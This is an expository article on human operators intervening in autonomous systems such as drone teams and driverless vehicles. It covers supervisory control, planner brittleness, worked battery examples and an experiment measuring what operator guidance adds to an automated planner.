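# Human intervention when autonomous systems meet conditions they were not designed for

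## What operator intervention is and when it is used

Operator intervention is any human action that changes what an autonomous system would otherwise have done. An autonomous system is a machine or group of machines that chooses and carries out actions toward a goal without step-by-step human commands. Examples include a team of drones searching a river, a driverless taxi and a Mars rover. Such systems follow plans, which can fail when an engine breaks, the weather worsens or the goals change partway through. A common safeguard is to have a person watch the system and, when there is trouble, change the plan, redirect a vehicle or take the controls.

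Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, compare it to an office in which a supervisor gives general directives and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. In the strict sense, a computer takes the place of the staff and closes the control loop by itself (it reads its sensors, acts, and reads them again), while one or more people set the starting conditions, receive information and make occasional adjustments. The simplest case they give is a lift operator who sees a late passenger and presses "door open" before the automatic door can shut.

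Sheridan and Hennessy divide the supervisor's job into planning, instructing the computer, monitoring, intervening and learning from what happened. They define intervening as interrupting automatic control to stop one task and start another, or to handle an emergency manually. They count small adjustments during automatic operation as monitoring. Later work on drones defines intervention more broadly to include giving the machine a fact that changes what it does next.

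### The planner and the operator's place

Many of these systems contain a planner, the software that decides which vehicle does which task, when and by what route. It compares possible plans using an objective function, a formula that gives each plan a score. In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues describe the planner in OPS-USERS, a test bed for teams of air and sea drones. Each vehicle bids on the tasks open to it according to how much each task would improve the score of its own plan, and the highest bidder gets the task. With four vehicles and ten tasks, the software could produce a plan in under a second, far faster than any person. But the formula accounts only for the variables its designers included, which makes planners brittle, meaning that their performance drops sharply when conditions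 leave the range the designers anticipated.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) sets out terms for the person's role. A human *in* the loop is part of the operating cycle, such as a pilot who authorises each stage of an attack, an example from *Principles into Practice*, a text on military AI. A human *on* the loop supervises and steps in only when necessary. With the human *out* of the loop, the machine runs without human input.

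These labels fit single functions better than whole systems. Cummings and colleagues call their OPS-USERS set-up "human-on-the-loop", but its operator is in the loop for weapon release, which requires human approval, and out of the loop for refuelling, which the software schedules alone. The operator is on the loop in the plain sense only for searching, because the operator can suggest where to look but the drones keep searching without suggestions.

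Designers also choose what happens when the operator does nothing. Under management by consent, the software acts only if the operator agrees, while under management by exception, it acts unless the operator objects in time.

Zilberstein (2015), in *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems*, describes three kinds of case in which a machine needs a person. The person may be better at seeing or inferring the situation. The person may be able to do something the machine cannot, such as climb stairs. Both may be able to do the job, but the person does it better (his example is removing a stuck light bulb without breaking it). The machine, an event, or the operator's own awareness of the scene can prompt the operator to step in. In unforeseen conditions the operator's awareness probably matters most, because a machine that has not detected a problem will not signal for help with it.

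### The main interventions, from shallow to deep

Interventions differ in how much of the automation's work they replace. In the most limited kind, the operator answers a query from the system. *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer, 2020) describes a river-rescue system under development with firefighters. When a drone's vision software flags a possible victim, it sends the picture to a person, who confirms it, rejects it or requests images from another angle. The operator can also volunteer information. In the paper's building-fire scenario, firefighters report smoke in a different part of the building to the system, and the drones revise their own survey plan. With driverless cars, this kind of help is called remote assistance. A remote operator answers a query from the car or suggests a path, and the car keeps control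 of its own driving.

Operators can intervene further by changing the planner's priorities. In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues modified OPS-USERS so that operators could change the objective function during a mission. Operators chose either one variable for the planner to score plans on or any combination of variables with equal weights. The planner then found a different plan based on the new objective, without the operator editing the plan directly.

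Operators can also add or remove tasks. In OPS-USERS, an operator who dislikes the drones' search pattern can right-click on a neglected area and create a search task with a priority and a time window. The operator does not choose which drone goes. The search software plans only four waypoints ahead, so its paths might not take a promising but distant area into account until someone creates a task there.

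When an operator asks for a new plan, the whole schedule is open to change. In OPS-USERS, the operator opens a screen that compares the current schedule with the planner's latest proposal, drags in tasks that the proposal left out, and has the planner recompute. If time, fuel or higher-priority work rules out a task, it pops back out of the display. The operator then accepts one of the new schedules or keeps the old one. Agrawal and colleagues include a more direct variant, in which the operator specifies which drone takes over the tracking.

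Teleoperation means driving or flying the vehicle directly from a distance. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) uses nested control loops to explain why this takes so much of an operator's attention. The innermost loop keeps the aircraft in stable flight, the next steers it along its route, and the outermost manages the mission and the sensors. If an inner loop fails, the loops outside it fail too. An operator who flies one drone by hand must therefore give priority to keeping it stable, and has little attention left for the mission or for any other drone.

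The last form of intervention, aborting, discards the most and requires the least knowledge, since the operator only has to be convinced that the current plan should stop, without having a better one. A moving vehicle cannot simply halt like a computer program, though, and whether stopping is safe depends on the state the system is left in. Zilberstein calls a state "live" if the system can still reach its goal, perhaps with human help, and a "dead end" if it cannot. The Curiosity rover on Mars enters a safe mode when it detects certain irregularities, then waits for engineers on Earth to build a new plan. Safe mode keeps the battery charged and the radio working, so the rover can wait without harm.

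Sometimes the standard abort is the wrong response. Most drones return to their launch point when the battery runs low. Agrawal and colleagues discussed with the US Navy a floating drone for man-overboard searches that would stay with the victim if no other rescuer was near. When its battery died, it would land on the water and serve as a beacon. An operator could still override that rule and send it home. Such an override changes what the drone is permitted to do, and it is hard to place on a scale of intervention depth because it may have no effect when the operator makes it but a large effect an hour later.

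### The five steps of a recovery

To recover successfully, the operator must detect that something is wrong, diagnose it, choose a response, command it and check that it worked. Sheridan's *Automation* lists diagnosing as a supervisory function separate from monitoring and intervening. The separation is justified because a person can see that a mission is going badly without knowing why.

Detection is hard because a supervisor cannot follow everything at once. Sheridan and Hennessy add that the levels of a complex system normally run fairly independently, which is efficient but hides what each is doing, so the supervisor struggles to work out the system's state when something abnormal happens. Displays help up to a point. OPS-USERS plots expected against actual performance, but it computes the expectation from a cost function fixed in advance, so the plot may never show a consideration the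 designers left out.

According to *The psychodynamics of human-machine interaction*, the operator must estimate the state of the system before helping and decide whether it needs human skill at all. Suppose two drones in a canyon each report a victim. If satellite signals are weak, their coordinates may not show whether they have found one person or two. A wrong answer either wastes a drone or leaves somebody in the water without one. Diagnosis is even harder when the software is opaque. Clare and colleagues note that operators get confused when they cannot tell how a planner reached its solution. An operator who sees only an odd-looking plan may be unable to tell whether it is a blunder or a clever move.

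An operator can choose a remedy that is infeasible, or one that fixes one problem but creates another. For example, a new search task takes a vehicle away from other work. OPS-USERS therefore has a "what if" query, which shows the operator how a change would affect the whole schedule before they send it.

Operators' commands fail mostly because of timing. People need time to switch between activities, and Zilberstein warns that they may respond late, wrongly or not at all. He cites driving research in which drivers who had not scanned across a curve some five to eight seconds before reaching it failed to slow down enough, so handing over control at the curve is too late. A command can also conflict with what the automation is already doing. In one of Agrawal and colleagues' scenarios, a tracking drone with a low battery has already begun an automatic search for its replacement when the operator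 picks one. The operator's command has to assign the new drone and suspend the search, or a third drone might arrive for the same job.

Someone then has to check that the command worked. The supervisor sees and acts only through the computer and, as Sheridan and Hennessy point out, may not know whether the computer is correcting its actions against fresh feedback or just executing instructions without it. An acknowledgement on the screen shows only that the command arrived, not that the drone is over the victim.

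### Motivated intervention, routine approval and interference

A motivated intervention is one an operator makes because they have noticed a specific mismatch between the plan and the situation. The firefighters' report of smoke is an example. Much of an operator's work does not involve such interventions. In OPS-USERS, the operator must approve every plan before it goes to the vehicles, and a button turns green and flashes when the software has found a schedule that it scores 10% higher than the current one. An operator who presses the button and accepts the schedule has taken part in the mission without changing what the planner would have done.

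Chiodo and colleagues give a formal test for this difference. They count a request for human input as "real" only if different answers could lead to different outputs. If the human can only let the process run or stop it, they call the arrangement trivial monitoring. The word "trivial" refers to the computation, and they accept that a stop button may matter a great deal for safety.

The power to veto matters only if operators use it. During the Iraq war the US Army's Patriot missile system, operating under management by exception, shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues treat the case as one of automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's recommendation without checking it. They report that the operators, who had too little training and confusing, often incorrect displays, had about 15 seconds to veto the computer's solution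 and did not do so.

The opposite fault is needless interference, in which the operator changes a plan that had nothing wrong with it, perhaps out of distrust or a wish to be doing something. Cummings and colleagues contrast "human guidance" with "human interference" and cite earlier research in which operators who refused to work with the automation could worsen the whole system's performance and add to their own workload. The result of an intervention doesn't show whether it was justified, since a well-founded change can still make things worse and a needless one can happen to help. To tell the difference, researchers need to know what the operator had seen as well as what the operator clicked.

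### Measuring what the human adds

The value a human adds is a difference between two outcomes:

*added value = outcome with the human − outcome of the automation-only baseline, under the same conditions*

The automation-only baseline is what the system achieves when no human changes its plans. Suppose a drone team loses an aircraft to engine failure and then finds 14 of 20 targets with an operator replanning, against 11 when the planner carries on alone. The operator has added three targets. If the same team finds 18 on a day without failures, the gap between 18 and 14 is the damage that remains after the operator's help, a different quantity. The added value can be zero, and it can be negative. (For outcomes where less is better, such as time or losses, the sign flips.)

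The baseline is hard to run because many systems cannot finish a mission without a person. OPS-USERS, for example, needs someone to identify targets and approve weapons. Cummings and colleagues therefore used a "perfectly obedient" operator, one person who completed 27 trials, accepted every proposed schedule and never created a search task. Because both sides of the comparison include routine approval, it isolates the value of changing the plan.

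Whether human input appears to improve a plan can also depend on how the plan is scored. Clare and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Forest and others in which six participants planned drone missions under instructions to maximise target value and minimise mission time. The best plans by those two measures came from an interface that did not let people modify the objective function. Participants later said they had also considered other factors, including their own tolerance for risk, so whether they had made the plans worse depends on whether the score should have included risk.

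### The kinds of evidence

Sheridan and Hennessy name three ways to study supervisors: watching real operations, building large simulations, and setting small laboratory tasks, which may leave out important conditions. Simulator experiments best fit the definition of added value because the experimenter can run the same storm or engine failure with and without an operator's guidance. They can measure how much a person adds, at least for problems the experimenter anticipated. Tests of replanning software without intervention measure how much of the loss the machine would have recovered anyway, and therefore how high the baseline should be.

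Field trials with robot teams can show whether a benefit persists on real terrain and with unreliable radio links. Records from driverless-taxi fleets provide evidence about what happens when many vehicles need help in the same hour, though no one can repeat a city's blackout without the human staff for comparison. Accident investigations can often establish which of the five steps failed and why. Because they start from failures, they don't show how often the same step succeeded.

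## Why automated plans fail in conditions their designers did not foresee

A planner calculates with a description of the world that its designers wrote in advance. If the world stops matching that description, the plan can fail even when the calculation has no errors. *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) attributes this brittleness to designers' inability to anticipate every scenario that could arise in use. The paper studies software that recommends a plan and leaves the decision to a person, but its explanation applies at least as well to planners that send commands straight to vehicles.

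Unforeseen scenarios are only one of the causes that Smith and colleagues list. Designers may also simplify the model on purpose, because a fuller one would cost too much, take too long or exceed the available technology. They may misjudge how the system will behave in some situations, or the finished software may differ from the intended design. These causes call for different precautions. For example, designers who leave out wind to save computing time can warn the operator about the omission, but they can't warn about a scenario they didn't think of.

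### Brittleness as behaviour at a boundary

Resilience engineering studies how people and machines keep working through surprises. David Woods, one of its founders, defines brittleness in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2016) as how fast a system's performance falls once events push it past its boundaries. Every system can adapt to only a limited range of conditions, called its envelope, because its resources are finite and its surroundings vary. The boundary is the zone at the edge of that envelope. It can be sharp or blurred, it can move, and engineers may misunderstand where it lies. Woods calls the opposite of brittleness graceful extensibility, the ability to stretch past the edge by bringing in new resources, responses and priorities. His example is an emergency department that reorganises itself after a mass-casualty event.

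A simple example shows how the two accounts differ. Suppose two delivery drones both cope with winds up to 30 km/h. At 35 km/h, one slows down and delivers half its parcels, while the other crashes. Their designers foresaw the same range of winds, yet only the second drone is brittle in Woods's sense. Better foresight can widen the range of conditions a drone handles, but it does not by itself change how the drone behaves beyond that range. Slides from the FAA (2022), the US aviation regulator, make the same distinction between robustness, which covers disturbances that engineers have modelled well, and the capacity to adapt near and beyond a system's limits.

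*Transgressing the boundaries* (2021), a post on the blog Surfing Complexity, compares how Woods and the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen describe the effects of economic pressure. For Rasmussen, pressure to be faster, better and cheaper pushes a system towards its safety boundary, whereas for Woods it makes the system perform worse near any of several boundaries. A planner can reproduce this on a small scale. If its objective function rewards every extra task but gives no value to spare battery, it will add tasks until the spare battery is used up, and the highest-scoring plan may have the least margin.

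Woods proposes to measure that margin. A system is saturated when current demands have used up its capacity for manoeuvre, leaving nothing for the next event. For a drone team, the remaining capacity could be the flight minutes that the current plan does not need. The theory needs such a measure because brittleness and graceful extensibility are opposites by definition. Saying that a system collapsed because it lacked extensibility explains nothing unless someone can measure the missing capacity separately. Much of the evidence Woods cites comes from case studies of organisations such as hospitals, armies and the space shuttle programme, and applying it to planning software relies partly on analogy.

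### Five causes in planning software

An automated plan may fail because the planner's objective function lacks a variable that matters. *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting* (Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues) describes a NASA simulation in which one pilot supervises four small drones that map a wildfire and the lines bulldozers cut to contain it. In real fires, such drones share the airspace with other firefighting aircraft. A planner that scored routes only by the length of line mapped per minute would rate a route across another aircraft's path as highly as one that avoided it. More computing time would not help, because the score would still not account for other aircraft.

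Sometimes a planner includes every relevant variable, but its weights no longer suit the conditions. Suppose it gives equal weight to the northern and southern edges of a fire, and the wind then drives the southern edge towards a village. If the weights are fixed, the planner keeps dividing the drones evenly. Woods describes a similar failure in organisations, getting stuck in outdated approaches, in which people explain away evidence that their usual method has stopped working, and he cites the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*. The planner's failure is simpler, because the software has no input through which information about the threat to the village could change the weights. Clare and colleagues added such an input by letting operators change the objective function during a mission.

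A planner with a short horizon can make early choices that reduce what the whole mission achieves. Suppose a drone can fly for 20 minutes. Two sites lie 3 minutes east of its base, five lie 8 minutes west, and neighbouring sites are a minute apart. A planner that looks two visits ahead sends the drone east, because it can complete two visits there in 4 minutes, against 9 in the west. The eastern trip takes 7 minutes, which leaves 13, too few for the 16-minute round trip to the western sites. The drone visits two sites, when it could have visited five by going west first. The search software in OPS-USERS plans four waypoints ahead, so it can make the same mistake over a longer sequence. Designers may accept this risk because a longer horizon takes more computing and depends on forecasts that may be wrong.

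A planner's record of what each vehicle can do may also be wrong. In one scenario of the NASA simulation, a single drone draws far more current than normal, so its battery runs out much sooner. Software that still based its plans on the normal drain would keep assigning the drone sites it could not reach. Conversely, if a healthy drone's radio drops out behind a ridge and the planner marks it as lost, the planner reassigns its sites to vehicles that are already busy.

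The fifth cause, failure to recognise that conditions are out of range, makes the others harder to catch. Woods (2025), in *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, draws on the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning about literal-minded machines, which cannot tell whether their model of the world fits the world they are in. *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (2024) describes how such a machine takes an action that is right according to its model, but in a world that the model doesn't match. Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, gives a driving example in which researchers put four black and white stickers on a stop sign and vision software read it as a 45 mph speed limit. Because a speed limit is an ordinary reading, nothing would have prompted a car that relied on it to slow down or ask for help.

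Engineers often respond to a failure of this kind by collecting more examples of it. Cummings doubts that this can go on indefinitely, because every new sensor and every new condition requires more data. The objection is fair, but it concerns the effort the method requires more than its results. Extra examples do widen the range of conditions a system can handle, and software that reads stickered signs correctly is safer than software that does not. In *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy*, Woods objects to the further hope that the next advance in algorithms will produce systems with no brittle limits. He argues that some limit always remains because resources are finite and conditions keep changing.

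### Recognising brittleness in practice

Testers can look for sudden drops in performance by making one condition steadily worse in simulation, such as the wind or the number of lost vehicles, and plotting how much of the mission the system completes. The plot shows whether performance declines gradually or drops sharply at some boundary, which average results from ordinary missions do not show. Some operators of large computing services run a version of this test on live systems. Woods reports that they tolerate small failures, even in important periods, because these failures show where the boundary is and which skills help people recover.

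Stalled vehicles are the most visible sign that a plan has failed. Cummings recounts the crash of a driverless shuttle that met a lorry backing up slowly to gain room. The lorry driver expected the shuttle to back up too, but the shuttle had no rule for the situation and could not reverse. Vehicles can also block one another while each follows a sensible rule. Two robots at a doorway, each programmed to wait for the other, will stand there until somebody intervenes. Woods calls it "working at cross-purposes" when actions that make sense locally defeat the common goal. A stall alone is weak evidence of failure, since stopping may be the safe choice.

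A plan that looks feasible but cannot be carried out is harder to spot, because the display looks normal until late in the mission. One clue is a growing gap between predicted and actual battery use. Another is a series of new schedules that each postpone the same tasks. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains that such clues arrive late because automatic control can camouflage a failure by correcting for it, so no trend appears until the problem is beyond control. An autopilot that adds power against a headwind keeps the drone on time, and for a while the only sign of trouble is faster battery drain. Once the reserve runs out, the system can no longer respond as fast as the trouble grows, which Woods calls decompensation.

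Bainbridge concludes that automatic systems should fail obviously and warns against copying the human ability to degrade gracefully, because a gradual decline can hide the fault from the person watching. Woods wants a system to find further resources when it nears its limit. These aims are compatible, though they seem to conflict. A drone that slows down to save battery, and immediately reports that it has done so and why, would satisfy both.

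People can also hide brittleness. Woods argues that systems as designed are more brittle than their owners realise, but fail less often than they otherwise would because people in various roles adapt to fill the gaps. If he is right, a good operating record with skilled staff is weak evidence that the automation itself is reliable, and the automation will often perform worse without them than they expect. Lay and Branlat, in *Noticing Brittleness, Designing for Resilience*, treat spotting weak points as a skill that people can learn.

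### A worked example

In an invented mission after a flood, three drones must photograph eight clinics near their base and four empty storage sheds far from it. Each drone has 100 units of battery above its landing reserve. In calm air, photographing a clinic uses 10 units and photographing a shed uses 30, including a share of the flight home. The mission therefore needs 8 × 10 + 4 × 30 = 200 units, and the drones have 300 in total.

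The planner scores every site equally and does not include wind in its calculations. It gives one drone a 60-unit route with two sheds, and gives each of the other two a 70-unit route with one shed and four clinics. On these routes, the drones could still photograph all twelve sites if their batteries drained 40% faster than normal.

One drone fails at take-off, and the planner immediately divides the sites between the other two. Each now has two sheds and four clinics, which use all 100 units of its capacity. The new plan still covers twelve sites, so its score is unchanged, but the spare capacity has fallen from 100 units to zero. The score doesn't measure how much extra drain the plan can tolerate, which has dropped from 40% to none.

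The planner's routes go far out first and finish near home. The first drone is to visit both its sheds and then its clinics. The second is to photograph one clinic on the way out, then its sheds, then its other clinics. But an unexpected wind doubles battery use, so visiting a clinic uses 20 units and visiting a shed uses 60. The first drone photographs one shed, sets off for the next, reaches its low-battery limit and turns back. The second photographs a clinic and a shed before it also has to turn back. Together they have photographed only three sites, and two of those are empty sheds.

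If an operator is monitoring the flights, they can see soon after take-off that both drones are using battery at twice the planned rate. Because both are affected, a shared cause such as wind is more likely than a bad battery. The operator deletes the four sheds, and the planner gives each drone four clinics, at 80 units. The team then serves eight sites, five more than before. If the operator acts only after each drone has photographed its first shed, the remaining battery covers three more clinics, for a total of six sites and a gain of three.

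The same decision can be good or bad, depending on the wind:

| Battery drain compared with calm air | Sites served on the planner's two-drone routes | Sites served if the operator drops the sheds at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 12 | 8 |
| 25% higher | 8 | 8 |
| 50% higher | 4 | 8 |
| Doubled | 3 | 8 |

The planner's column shows the sudden drop in performance that a tester would look for. The last column shows the drawback of playing safe, because an operator who drops the sheds in calm air loses four sites for no benefit.

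In this case the operator helped by knowing a fact missing from the planner's model, and did not need to plan better than the software. Had the planner known how much battery each site really used, it would have favoured the clinics even with equal scores, because a clinic uses a third as much as a shed. The operator could have entered the correct drain rate and let the planner replan. Software that updated the rate from battery readings would already have had that fact and needed no help.

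In the NASA simulation, one drone's battery drained too fast in the first scenario, and bad weather affected all four drones in the second. An automated assistant recommended a response to each problem, such as landing every drone when visibility fell. The team left the combination of poor visibility and fast battery drain to future work. Automated plans are likely to be brittle when problems combine, because even ten problems that designers foresee can form forty-five different pairs.

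### What an intervention is worth on average

The gain of five sites assumes an operator who notices the problem and solves it promptly. The following formula, which is the author's illustration and comes from no published study, allows for operators who do not:

*value = P(notice) × P(right fix in time) × gain − cost of needless interventions*

P(notice) is the probability that the operator notices the trouble. P(right fix in time) is the probability that an operator who has noticed it makes the right change soon enough. Suppose these are 0.8 and 0.6, and the full gain from a successful intervention is 5 sites. Suppose also that needless interventions lose 0.5 sites per troubled mission, as they would if the operator dropped the four sheds in calm air once for every eight troubled missions. The value is then 0.8 × 0.6 × 5 − 0.5 = 1.9 sites per troubled mission, well under half of the full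 gain. It falls to zero if P(right fix in time) drops to 0.125.

The second probability covers every step of recovery after detection. An operator with a wrong mental picture of the system can make mistakes in both diagnosing and correcting a failure, according to work from 1976 cited in a review by MITRE, a US research organisation. The illustration also leaves out any harm from a wrong fix. If two more sites were lost each time the operator noticed a problem but failed to solve it, the value would drop by 0.8 × 0.4 × 2 = 0.64, to about 1.3.

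*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) uses a similar method to compare a person with a machine at detecting failures. It weighs each one's misses and false alarms by the losses from wrong decisions and the gains from right ones. The method also accounts for how often failures occur (the prior probability of failure), which can reverse the result. Suppose only one mission in ten has real trouble, and the operator wrongly drops the sheds in one calm mission out of ten. There are nine calm missions for each troubled one, so needless interventions now lose 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 sites per troubled mission, while successful ones still gain 2.4. The same operator now causes a net loss of 1.2 sites per troubled mission. As automation becomes more reliable, a lower rate of false alarms is enough for an operator to do more harm than good.

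### Whether human reasoning can repair brittleness

The usual argument for keeping a person involved is that people reason from knowledge when the rules don't cover a situation. Cummings explains this with four levels of behaviour, three of them from Rasmussen, with uncertainty rising at each level. Keeping a car in its lane takes skill, stopping at a stop sign follows a rule, recognising a stop sign half-hidden by leaves takes knowledge, and judging what to do when several signs conflict takes expertise. People fill in missing information from context and experience, so a driver can infer where a snow-covered lane line runs without having studied thousands of snowy roads. The drone operator who concludes from two fast-draining batteries that there must be wind is reasoning the same way.

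This argument's claims about machines go out of date faster than its claims about people. Cummings was writing about the machine-learning systems of around 2020, and their failure to read a half-hidden sign is weak evidence about software built since. The argument depends only on the narrower claim that the planner in use lacks some knowledge its operator has, which has to be checked for each system.

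There is some evidence that people make up for these failures. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that designers tend to treat the variability of human performance as a liability, though few of their own safety measures would work without it. Woods's 2025 slides summarise a re-analysis by Rayo and others of eighteen aviation incidents and accidents, which found that flight crews play a central part in resolving automation misbehaviour, mostly by changing which automatic systems are active. Because the sample consists of flights on which something went wrong, it shows that crews do this repair work but not how often they succeed.

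Bainbridge argues that operators can devise a new strategy for an unusual situation only if they know the process well, and that they develop this knowledge by using it and getting feedback on whether it worked. Rare events provide little opportunity for either. Simulators help with events that the trainer knows about, but nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training has to teach general strategies instead of specific responses. Written procedures cannot cover every possibility either, and Bainbridge finds it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. She adds that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

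When an automated plan meets an event its designers did not foresee, a human operator's advantage depends on how much of their ordinary experience applies. Some events are new to the planner but familiar to the person. For example, anyone who has flown a drone on a gusty day knows that wind drains the battery faster, and can use that knowledge on a mission they have never flown. An operator who has only ever watched a screen has less of this experience. Other events, such as an unknown interaction between two pieces of software, are new to both the planner and the person. The operator then has only general strategies to fall back on, and may do better to abort than to attempt a clever repair.

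People may fail to use relevant knowledge if they see the machine's recommendation first. Smith and colleagues found in their flight-planning experiments that a poor computer recommendation, shown early, could strongly influence people towards a poor decision. The crews in the eighteen aviation cases faced a related difficulty, because one automatic system could conceal the misbehaviour of another. Human and machine errors are therefore not independent. P(notice) may be lowest in the missions where the planner is wrong, in which case an estimate from routine missions would overstate what the operator adds.

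## Experiments comparing a guided planner with the planner alone

The most direct measurement of what an operator adds to an automated planner comes from an experiment on OPS-USERS that Cummings and colleagues published in the *Proceedings of the IEEE* in 2012. Operators who guided the planner found up to 50% more targets than the planner did when nobody changed its plans. That figure may not hold for other operators or for planners with different weaknesses.

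### The search problem

In OPS-USERS, one operator supervises four simulated vehicles: a rotary-wing drone, a fixed-wing drone, a boat and an armed drone. An unknown number of targets move around a map. The operator and vehicles must find as many as possible, track the hostile and unidentified ones, and destroy the hostile ones. The operator identifies each target, gives it a priority and approves every missile launch.

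The software plans at two levels. At the ground station, a central planner proposes a list of tasks, which the operator can accept, reject or alter through "what if" queries. The vehicles then divide the approved tasks among themselves by auction, with each task going to the highest bidder. This lets them swap tasks quickly and keep working even if the link to the ground station fails. But a newly proposed task cannot enter the auction until the operator approves it, and the wait for approval affected the results.

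Searching works differently, because the vehicles do it in their spare time, when the next scheduled task leaves them more time than the journey needs. The software divides the map into cells and stores, for each cell, the probability that it contains an undiscovered target. When a vehicle's sensor passes over a cell, the software lowers that probability:

*new probability = old probability × (1 − fraction of the cell observed)*

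A vehicle that sees three-quarters of a cell with a 20% chance of holding a target therefore lowers the chance to 5%. The probability also spreads between cells, because targets move. In each time step, the software takes the chance that a target crosses from its cell into one particular neighbour to be:

*(expected target speed × time step) ÷ (number of open neighbouring cells × length of the cell's edge)*

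Suppose targets move at 2 metres per second through cells 100 metres wide, each with four open neighbours. Each second, a target has a 2 ÷ 400 = 0.5% chance of entering each neighbour, and so a 2% chance of leaving its cell. After a minute, the chance that it has left at least once is about 70%. Ground that a vehicle cleared early in the mission will therefore need another search later.

This is a reasonable description of the problem, but the weakness is in how the vehicles use it. Each vehicle compares possible routes and takes the one most likely to reveal something new, not counting cells that a teammate's route already covers. The number of possible routes grows exponentially with their length. With three possible directions at every waypoint, for example, there are 81 routes of four waypoints and 531,441 routes of twelve. The designers limited routes to four waypoints so that each vehicle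 could plan once a second.

When an operator creates a search task beyond that range, it enters the auction alongside tracking and refuelling. This changes where the team searches and may also change how long it spends searching, since a scheduled search doesn't have to wait for spare time.

### Design and results

Thirty-one people each ran three 10-minute missions after about half an hour of training. A green button and a sound prompted them to replan every 30 seconds in one mission, 45 in another and 120 in the third. OPS-USERS could usually produce an improved plan every 10 seconds, but the experimenters held back the extra plans to keep the prompts at a fixed rate.

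The automation-only baseline came from the "perfectly obedient" operator, who ran nine missions at each interval without changing a plan or adding a search task. This operator generally responded to each prompt in less than half a second, having nothing to decide. The guided missions came from nine of the 31 participants, who altered about 30% of the schedules the planner proposed.

| Measure | Guided planner compared with the obedient baseline |
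|---|---|
| Area searched | Up to 30% more at the 30-second and 45-second intervals; no significant difference at 120 seconds |
| Targets found | Up to 50% more, and over 20% more at every interval |
| Time that found targets stayed tracked | No measurable gain |
| Hostile targets destroyed | No significant difference |

The nine guiding operators spent an average of 44% of the mission on tasks other than monitoring, well below the 70% at which performance fell in earlier studies. They had time to think about the search, but an operator with more vehicles or more frequent alarms might not.

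### Why guidance helped with searching only

The gap in area searched closed at 120 seconds because the unguided planner did better. The guided operators covered about as much ground at 120 seconds as at 45, while the obedient baseline covered more each time the interval lengthened. Cummings and colleagues think longer intervals give the vehicles more time to search, because new tracking and strike tasks have to wait for the next approval.

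This makes the area result less impressive than it looks. At the short intervals, a designer could perhaps have obtained much of the same improvement without a skilled operator by making the planner ask for approval less often. The experiment therefore shows that guidance can usefully make up for a badly chosen replanning interval, but choosing a better interval would cost less than employing a skilled operator.

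Changing the interval would not have eliminated the difference in targets found. At 120 seconds, the unguided planner covered about as much ground as the guided one, but the guided one still found over 20% more targets. Cummings and colleagues suggest that people were better at judging where to look and when to revisit an area. This fits a search for moving targets, in which a vehicle can cover the whole map and still miss a target that moved into a cell after the sensor had passed. However, the performance measures did not count revisits, so this explanation remains an interpretation.

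Operators could do little to improve tracking because the software already kept targets tracked for 79–99% of the time. It calculates when to revisit each target from how fast the uncertainty about the target's position grows. A person can't do this calculation faster, and could help only by finding a target again after the vehicles had lost it. Operators might have been able to help more on harder missions with more targets per vehicle.

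Once the operator marked a target as hostile, the armed drone shadowed it until ordered to fire. Guidance made no detectable difference to destroying hostile targets. The p-value was 0.974, which means that if guidance had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 97 times in 100. An operator identified targets and approved launches in both conditions, so the comparison tested only the effect of changing the plan.

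### Limits of the 50% figure

The comparison includes only nine of the 31 operators, the best performers. A statistical clustering of the data showed that only these nine had followed the instruction to consider a new plan when prompted. Cummings and colleagues call them "collaborators". The other 22 performed significantly worse.

There is a case for including only the operators who collaborated, because someone who ignores the planner's proposals provides little evidence about what cooperation can achieve, just as patients who don't take their pills provide little evidence about what a drug does. But an organisation staffing a control room needs to know how all its operators would perform with the planner, just as a health service deciding whether to pay for a drug needs to know what happens to everyone who is prescribed it. That overall result can depend heavily on the operators whom the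 comparison omits. As an invented example, suppose the nine collaborators found 40% more targets than the baseline and the other 22 only matched it. The average gain across all 31 would be about 12%. If the 22 instead found 20% fewer targets than the baseline, the average would be a loss of about 3%.

Using a single baseline operator is a smaller problem. Accepting every plan takes no judgement, so a second obedient operator would probably have behaved much like the first. But the operator's speed and accuracy at identifying targets did affect the results, and this person had 27 missions to practise, while each participant had three. This extra practice would raise the baseline and make the measured gain too small. Using one person also reduced the variation between baseline missions, as the experimenters intended, which makes a difference between the conditions easier to detect.

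More seriously, the experiment cannot separate the effects of editing schedules from those of creating search tasks, because the collaborators did both and the obedient operator did neither. *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles* (Clare, 2013) provides indirect evidence that the search tasks mattered a good deal. Clare built a computer model of the operator and planner working together and varied 21 of its inputs by 10% each. Only two changed the area searched by 4% or more: the basic rate at which operators created search tasks, and the speed at which the automation searched unaided. This evidence is limited because the model assumes that operators improve the search by creating tasks.

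Software could create some search tasks too, so it matters to designers how much of the gain depends on human judgement and how much comes simply from looking more than four waypoints ahead. A simple rule might use the probabilities the planner already stores to add a task every minute in the part of the map with the highest total probability of containing a target. Repeating the experiment with this rule in the baseline would show how much each factor contributes.

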